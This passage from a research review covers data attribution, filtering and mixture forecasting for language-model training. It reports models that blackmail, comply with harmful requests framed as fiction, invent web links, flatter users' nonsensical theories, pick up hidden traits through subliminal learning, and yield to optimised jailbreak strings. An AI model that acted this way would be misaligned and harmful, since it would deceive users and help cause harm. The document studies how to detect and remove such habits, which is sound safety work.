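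This test favoured the judge, because risky financial advice is easy to recognise and the developers knew what they were looking for. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes a harder task, in which every example was bad and the aim was to find the worst. Removing a random 20 per cent of the career advice left the misalignment rate at about 45 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent with the most influence lowered it only to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the least influence raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing the examples that a harmful-content classifier rated worst had almost no effect.

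Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that behaviours added in a separate round of fine-tuning are often easier for interpretability tools to detect than behaviours mixed into the original post-training. It did not test these attribution methods, but the concern applies most directly to methods that read activations.

### Whether broad habits depend on most of the data

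Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why filtering failed. Each example in the dataset might teach a little of the habit. Or the model might have learned the habit before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant character, in which case almost any examples of an assistant answering questions could bring it out.

Either way, no small group of examples is responsible. Suppose any 5,000 of the 25,000 examples were enough to produce the habit fully. If the developer removed 6,250, the remaining 18,750 would still produce it, however well the developer had chosen which to remove. Each example's own influence would be close to zero, so the ranking would be mostly noise. Google DeepMind makes the general point that attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few examples and works poorly when any large enough subset would produce the behaviour.

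This explanation predicts that training on unrelated data should also produce the habits. Rosser and Lee tested this by fine-tuning one model on coding problems alone and another on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared in both models, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal, the only behaviour that filtering could remove, did not increase at all, as the explanation predicts. It returned when they added the examples that their judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data.

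Other tests suggest that the model had these habits before fine-tuning. The mid-trained model often strayed from the question, and only 14.5 per cent of its responses were usable as an assistant's answers. Starting the model's reasoning with "Okay" or counting only the usable answers brought most of its behaviour scores close to the fine-tuned model's. Much of the apparent change during fine-tuning came from the model learning to stay on task.

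Validation of feelings is harder to explain. Rosser and Lee cut off responses just before a behaviour appeared and had models from before and after fine-tuning complete them. For most behaviours both models did so similarly, but validation and refusal seemed to be new in the fine-tuned model. Yet filtering affected only refusal. When the researchers started from a checkpoint before mid-training, removing the top 10 per cent of examples did reduce validation somewhat. Mid-training may have taught the model some of this behaviour, since its data included Tülu 3, the source of some of the later fine-tuning data. That still doesn't explain why validation looked new in the completion test.

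#### Objections and replies

Most surprisingly, Rosser and Lee found that removing the asterisks that mark bold text from training examples did not reduce how many of the model's answers used it. A commenter said that the original test had edited only the coding examples, and found in a quick replication with Claude's help that removing the asterisks from the right data did reduce bold text. The commenter also found bold text in 69 per cent of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29 per cent in the original study, possibly because the questions were different. They cautioned that their replication might contain subtle errors and asked for the code. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the bold-text result is weak evidence that editing data does not work.

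Another commenter considered the post's title misleading, and one of the post's authors agreed that the work was not relevant to pretraining data. A third commenter pointed out that Olmo's mid-training data already resembles its fine-tuning data, and was told that this was why the team had repeated some experiments from the earlier checkpoint.

Researchers also disagreed about the cause. One who had seen hidden traits survive filtering in a different experiment suggested that training strengthens a whole persona, whose traces are spread across the text in ways that people cannot interpret. The authors replied that the traces might be ordinary but subtle, in which case a sufficiently informed judge could find the responsible text. If a dataset transmits a liking for Catholicism, for example, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every document leans slightly towards it.

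The study was also too small to rule out modest effects. Each behaviour had 100 test questions. If answers were scored yes or no for the behaviour, and about half showed it, two models would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The fine-tuned model was also a rough copy of the released Olmo 3, with 49 per cent usable answers compared with Olmo 3's 98 per cent. So the results are good evidence that removing a tenth of the data does not eliminate these habits, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

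The two Olmo studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Goodfire traced a loss of refusal to preference pairs that directly rewarded it, and refusal was also the exception in Rosser and Lee's experiments. The studies also differ in training stage and dataset size, so nobody yet knows whether filtering preference pairs would remove a habit such as bold text.

### Harmful effects of harmless-looking data

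Attribution is most useful when reading the data doesn't reveal which examples cause a behaviour. Reddy and colleagues searched Tülu 3 for examples that make models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, though few of these examples look harmful. They ranked examples by how similar their gradients were to those of 43,469 unsafe responses, removed the top 20 per cent, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. They then attacked each model with harmful requests that included a string of characters optimised to make it comply.

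| Model | Successful attacks, all data | After removal by a judge | After removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Removing a random 20 per cent also worked less well than the gradient method. Scores on general tests stayed mostly the same, so the gradient method had not simply made the models worse at everything.

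The removed examples included many failed attempts to run Python code, arithmetic told as a story, and simple requests to write a function. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers to simple requests may strengthen a general habit of complying, but they did not test this by removing only those examples. Their method also linked insecure code to the broadly harmful answers of models trained on it, though its accuracy varied widely between models. Given one insecure and one secure example, it ranked the insecure one higher 86.5 per cent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 per cent for a Qwen model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

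In the attack tests, one small Qwen model ranked the data for all three models, but *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that influence scores can differ considerably between models. For car advice, most models' scores correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering was usually less effective with another model's scores, so developers should preferably compute scores with the model they intend to train.

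Subliminal learning is even harder to trace, because the text has no visible connection with the trait. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three attribution methods on number sequences that passed a teacher model's favourite animal to a student model. EK-FAC was the most reliable, but its success varied with the model and the animal. For a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on only the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest scores produced the same preference as training on all of them. For elephants, the ranking was much less informative. Nearly every method failed on Olmo 3 when it scored whole sequences instead of tokens.

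The trait seems to depend on a small number of tokens scattered over many sequences. If so, averaging the scores over a sequence hides the signal, and weighting a whole source is even less precise. A developer can instead leave chosen tokens out of the loss, which gives each token a weight of zero or one. The best way to choose them was to find tokens that would have been different if the teacher had preferred another animal. This requires training other teachers for comparison, which a developer cannot do without knowing which trait to look for.

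*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Choosing a correction

Once a developer has found likely causes, they have several ways to act on them.

| Correction | Effect on what the flagged examples teach | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Eliminates it | 63% fewer harmful answers in Olmo 2 | Other examples may support the same behaviour |
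| Downweight | Reduces it in proportion | No direct comparison in these studies | Weaker than removal |
| Swap preference labels | Reverses it | 78% fewer harmful answers in Olmo 2 | Reverses useful lessons too |
| Replace responses | Teaches something else on the same prompts | Removed two traits from Gemini 3 Flash | Needs good responses from another model or person |
| Add counterexamples | Leaves it in place and opposes it | Fewer wrongful contradictions in Tülu 3 | Must cover the situations where the behaviour appears |

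The loss commonly used in preference tuning shows why swapping a pair's labels has a stronger effect than removing the pair. Let m be how much the model has increased its preference for the chosen response since tuning began. The loss on one pair is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. At the start, m is zero and the slope of the loss is −β/2. Swapping the labels changes the slope to +β/2, while removing the pair changes it to zero, so a swap changes the first training step by twice as much. In Olmo 2, swapping did not double the reduction achieved by removal, which would have exceeded 100 per cent, and the effects of the pairs need not add linearly.

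Swapping a pair's labels works only if the model should learn the rejected response. One of Goodfire's top-ranked prompts asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Some developers would want the model to refuse, but others would consider the poem acceptable satire. Swapping labels on such pairs teaches the model to refuse such requests, and both swapping and removal slightly increased wrongful refusals. Swapping also slightly lowered maths scores. A developer can limit these side effects by reading a sample of the flagged pairs and swapping only those with clearly wrong labels.

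When it is unclear which flagged examples are harmful, downweighting them all is a compromise between keeping and removing them. If half of them are harmless and useful, halving the weight of the whole set keeps some of the benefit of the useful examples while weakening the effect of the harmful ones. For a small change, the linear approximation predicts that halving the weight has half the effect of removal. If an unwanted behaviour persists after its clearest examples are removed, downweighting those examples instead is unlikely to help.

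For supervised fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to swapping labels is replacing the responses. Google DeepMind found that this removed blackmail and date confusion, while deleting the same prompts did not. Replacement also gives a cleaner test of whether the data caused the behaviour, because the prompts stay the same and the developer can replace any amount of data without shrinking the dataset. However, the new responses can introduce new traits, especially if another language model writes them.

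Adding counterexamples makes most sense when the original data teaches something useful but the model applies it too widely, as when Tülu 3 contradicted true facts. It is less dependable against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tested several defences, including harmless examples chosen to counter the misalignment. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, none fully prevented broad misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task.

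Developers often combine corrections, so it is hard to tell which one worked. For example, OpenAI's response to the goblin habit included both filtering data and changing the reward.

Removing data can also weaken an ability but leave most of it intact. Suppose one model scores 36 per cent on a hacking test, and its successor would score 90 but scores 81 because the developer took cyberattack material out of its training data. The removal would then have taken away only a sixth of the gain. Hacking relies heavily on programming and debugging, which the remaining data would still teach. Such a test measures ability, and the model's willingness to help an attacker may change by a different amount.

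After any correction, a developer needs to retrain the model and compare it with one trained on data with an equal number of random changes. The apparent success with ethical frameworks shows why they should also check behaviours other than the target. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took more time and money than attribution, which is one reason to forecast what a model will learn from a dataset before training it, as Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* proposes.

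## Predicting the effect of a mixture before the full training run

A developer who could forecast a mixture's effect would need fewer rounds of training, scoring and adjusting. To make a forecast, a developer can fit a formula to trial runs, which are smaller or shorter training runs used to estimate the mixture's effect at full size, or average the parameters of models that were each trained on a single source. For preference data, a developer can also look for the concepts that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Most published forecasts are of loss, some of test scores, and only a few of dispositions.

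### Fitting a formula to trial runs

A formula that predicts loss from data shares is called a mixing law. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give one for fine-tuning. If the training set has N tokens and Nᵢ of them come from source i, the loss on new examples from that source is

Lᵢ = Cᵢ × [Nᵢ + kᵢ(N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ]^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

As data grows, the loss falls towards Eᵢ but never below it. The term with kᵢ converts data from the other sources into an equivalent number of tokens from source i. For the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, β was 0.051 for general instructions, so doubling the equivalent data removes only about 3.5 per cent of the loss above Eᵢ.

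To fit the law, Li and colleagues trained a model on 660,000 tokens each of instructions, maths and code. They then changed one source at a time to a third, half, twice and three times that amount, for 13 trial runs in all. A program uses the fitted law to find the shares with the lowest total loss at the full budget. Each source's first tokens help most, so the program tends to spread the weight across sources.

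The fit is fragile, since it estimates five numbers per source from five measurements. The amount of other data stays constant across those measurements, so the trial runs can determine only a single value that combines k and α, not each separately. The law also lumps all the other sources together, so it cannot represent chat data that helps with code but not with maths.

The law's mixtures were still close to the best ones. Li and colleagues compared them with a grid search over 21 mixtures, using four models and three budgets. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. On average, the law's mixture had a perplexity 0.66 per cent above the best in the grid, and in two of the twelve comparisons it beat every mixture in the grid. The largest gap was for Qwen2.5-0.5B at 200 million tokens, where the law's mixture had a perplexity of 2.821 and the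 best in the grid had 2.762.

They also reweighted the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the original mixture's figure first in each column.

| Source | Share, per cent | Perplexity on the source | Related test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 16.4 → 19.3 | 3.53 → 3.41 | 47.7 → 53.8 |
| Knowledge | 5.8 → 16.9 | 1.88 → 1.77 | 75.4 → 76.5 |
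| Maths | 57.8 → 12.8 | 1.29 → 1.37 | 86.1 → 80.4 |
| Code | 13.3 → 10.1 | 1.68 → 1.64 | 44.5 → 68.3 |
| Precise instructions | 2.1 → 15.6 | 2.17 → 2.06 | 65.3 → 51.2 |
| Safety | 4.7 → 25.3 | 2.21 → 2.23 | 47.4 → 52.7 |

The average test score rose from 61.1 to 63.8, but an equal split of tokens among the six sources scored 63.6 without any trial runs. Without the coding test, the average would have fallen from 64.4 to 62.9. On the original mixture, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse at coding than the eight-billion-parameter one, which scored 47.0, so the baseline may have been unusually poor. For Qwen2.5-32B, using the same number of examples from each source scored 68.5, slightly better than the 68.0 from the law's mixture.

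Lower loss did not reliably mean better test scores. Perplexity on precise instructions improved while the related score fell by 14 points. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the source was small and its new share meant repeating it many times. With Orca, a collection whose sources they defined by origin instead of by skill, test scores did not follow perplexity at all. The safety score averages a toxicity test and TruthfulQA, neither of which counts refusals, so nobody knows whether five times as much safety data made the model refuse more harmless requests.

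Mixture laws for pretraining usually include model size, and the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes two forms. In the additive form, the mixture changes only the loss floor, so the best mixture is the same at every size. In the joint form, the mixture also changes how much the model gains from more parameters or data, so the best mixture can shift as either grows.

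Recent experiments found that the best mixture can change with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a law only to models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a model with a billion. At the larger size, that mixture gave a lower loss than the one that was best for the small models. It also matched the mixture chosen by a law fitted to data that included billion-parameter models.

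*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) was less successful at predicting loss for a model size left out of the fitting. R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.65 for German and 0.73 for maths, and no model was larger than 900 million parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) extends a law to predict benchmark accuracy directly. Its mixtures beat those of other methods on models of up to 55 billion parameters, although the largest model uses only 1.2 billion parameters per token.

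### Averaging single-source models

In *MergeMix*, Wang and colleagues avoided training a model on every candidate mixture. They trained a separate copy of one checkpoint on each source and averaged the results. If θ₀ is the checkpoint and θᵢ is the copy trained on source i, the stand-in for a mixture is

merged θ = θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + wₖ(θₖ − θ₀)

After T small steps of size η, the copy trained on source i has moved by about −ηTgᵢ, so the merged model has moved by about −ηT(w₁g₁ + … + wₖgₖ). To a first approximation, training on the mixture would move the model by the same amount. This approximation becomes less accurate with longer training, because in a real mixture each source's gradient changes as the model learns from the other sources, whereas each copy learns from only one. Wang and colleagues therefore trained each copy for only 5 billion tokens.

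Training four copies took 20 billion tokens, a hundredth of what the manual search used. The team scored 40 merged models, fitted a regression to the scores, and trained models in full on 12 mixtures to check the predictions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.92 overall, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two are unrelated. It ranged from 0.72 for language tests to 0.98 for knowledge tests. Merged models' scores differed consistently from those of trained models, so the method predicts the order of mixtures but not their scores.

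The chosen mixture averaged 58.4, half a point above the best manual mixture. It also beat the manual mixture on a model with 16 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. But both models use 1.4 billion parameters per token, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer between sizes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Decouple Searching from Training*, training a model on each of 96 mixtures for 50 billion tokens. To predict the results, they merged seven copies that had each trained on 30 billion tokens. The merged models' predictions had a rank correlation with the real results of 0.81 across all the mixtures but only 0.59 among the best quarter. Short trial runs using about the same total compute reached 0.53 and 0.20. On general tests, the merged models ranked the best quarter no better than chance. Merging is therefore more useful for ruling out poor mixtures than for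 choosing between good ones.

A merged model can write responses, so a developer could test its warmth or refusals directly, though neither team did this. The averages might also miss behaviour that depends on how sources interact, such as when counterexamples in one source limit a habit that another teaches.

### Thresholds that small trials miss

Trial runs can also mislead because models learn almost nothing from some sources below a certain share of the data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web text with invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with details such as a birth date and an employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up 25 per cent of the data or less, but its accuracy rose steadily as their share increased beyond 30 per cent. For a model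 with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero at a 30 per cent share to 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share.

Longer training barely helped. At a 20 per cent share, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity to store information, which training tends to use where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 10 or the loss on web text by 3. If the data is 20 per cent biographies and 80 per cent web text, the gains are 0.2 × 10 = 2 for biographies and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for web text, so the capacity goes to web text. All the biographies are equally common, so the same comparison applies to each of them and the model learns none. The two gains are equal when biographies make up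 about 23 per cent of the data. At 25 per cent, the gains are 2.5 for biographies and 2.25 for web text, so learning biographies becomes worthwhile.

A larger model can store the most useful patterns in web text and still have capacity left. If another unit of capacity lowered its web loss by only 1, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. If the loss on web text above its floor falls in proportion to M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity, the frequency a fact needs before the model learns it is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but their experiments gave 1.152. With an exponent of 1.152, a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model a tenth of the size to learn it.

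A developer who tried such a source on a small model would see no benefit and might drop it, even though the full-size model would have learned a lot from it. Removing part of the source can help. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies and kept the source's share the same, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and the larger model's accuracy across the full set rose from near zero to 37 per cent.

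They found similar thresholds for learning to calculate the slope of a line. Real datasets contain facts of varying frequency and difficulty, so the score for a whole source may rise gradually even if each fact has its own threshold. Dispositions may follow a different pattern, because a tendency such as flattery probably takes much less capacity to learn than a million biographies. In Google DeepMind's experiment, less than 1 per cent of the data was enough to increase blackmail. Misalignment does not always rise steadily with the share of bad data.

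### Whether rankings carry over to larger models

A developer who only needs to choose between datasets doesn't need exact predictions, as long as the better dataset in a small run is also better in a large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. When they compared two datasets, the one that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion about 80 per cent of the time. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of compute.

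Some tests were much easier to forecast than others. Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, which has simple science questions, but almost no amount of small-scale training helped with BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. Measuring the probability a small model gave to the correct answer often worked better than counting correct answers. For five benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests, this method chose correctly over 80 per cent of the time with 0.01 per cent of the large model's compute.

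Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset, while companies tune the settings to the data they have chosen. In their comparison of a web dataset with a version from which more duplicates had been removed, a slight increase in one setting, the learning rate, reversed which dataset looked better.

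They then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three model families they tried. One training step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

−η gᵥ·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient on the training data, and gᵥ and H are the gradient and second derivatives of the held-out loss. When η is tiny, the first term dominates. It reflects how similar the training text is to the held-out text, and that similarity tends to rank datasets in the same order at different model sizes.

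Their largest models also had only a billion parameters, and no text was repeated, so the result may not apply to small curated sources with high weights. A model trained at such a low learning rate also changes very little, so it is probably a poor guide to habits that appear only after long training. Both studies measured loss and benchmark scores, not dispositions.

### Reading preference data for concepts

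Forecasts of loss have the most evidence, drawn from many mixtures and model sizes. There is enough evidence on forecasts of test scores to show that they often rank mixtures correctly but also often misjudge the size of a mixture's effect. The evidence on forecasts of dispositions comes from a few recent experiments, most of which analysed the data instead of making trial runs.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe the method that Goodfire calls predictive data debugging. They pass each preference pair through the model before preference tuning and use a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's activations into features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as refusal. They group features that tend to be active together and give each pair a score for each group:

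u = (features active in the preferred response − features active in the rejected one) / features in the group

They also sort the pairs by topic, without regard to which response was preferred, and calculate

Δ = average u within the topic − average u in all other pairs

A positive Δ predicts that preference tuning will strengthen the concept on that topic. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes differences across the whole dataset, such as longer preferred responses that activate more features of every kind.

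Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo 3 models. They tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on it and compared the model's responses before and after. The forecasts explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much the concepts changed overall. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained only 58 per cent, partly because many of those kinds each made up about 0.1 per cent of the data.

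These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the team measured the changes with the same features it used for the forecasts, on prompts from the same dataset. Separate tests of behaviour are better evidence. The method predicted that refusals would weaken, and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests after tuning. In many of the preference pairs responsible for this change, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction and the preferred response complied.

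The prompt-specific forecasts revealed stranger habits. After tuning, the model added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of the links were invented. It praised users for nonsensical theories about physics, although its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed. It became better at naming the benchmark that a question came from. It also wrote enthusiastic fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which developers would be unlikely to test for. It had been trained to accept this request by pairs whose rejected response was a polite refusal.

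To test the method on a problem with a known cause, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to the responses for 5 per cent of the prompts in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and Goodfire reports that the method found the cause.

Correcting the habits was harder than finding them. Bhalla and colleagues tried remedies including filtering the data and subtracting a concept's score from the reward. Of the four prompt-specific habits, only the invented links became less common by a statistically reliable amount, and they were still more common than before tuning. The fan fiction persisted after filtering, possibly because the earlier fine-tuning data contained even more of it. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced emojis and tables as well.

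In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast the effect of hidden preferences in data that looks harmless. They average a model's activations over the training examples before training it on them. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the data favours pandas in some hidden way, the model should name pandas more often. The table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

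| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge that read the data predicted none of these changes. The forecast got the direction right for three of the four, but it badly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. The figures are also the best results from a range of multiples, and a developer with a new dataset would not know which multiple to use.

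The forecast took roughly a fifth to a quarter as long as fine-tuning the same model, so for a dataset of this size, fine-tuning the model and testing it would usually be better. Every example in these datasets came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues did not mix in ordinary data, so their results don't show how the forecasts would change with a source's share of the data.
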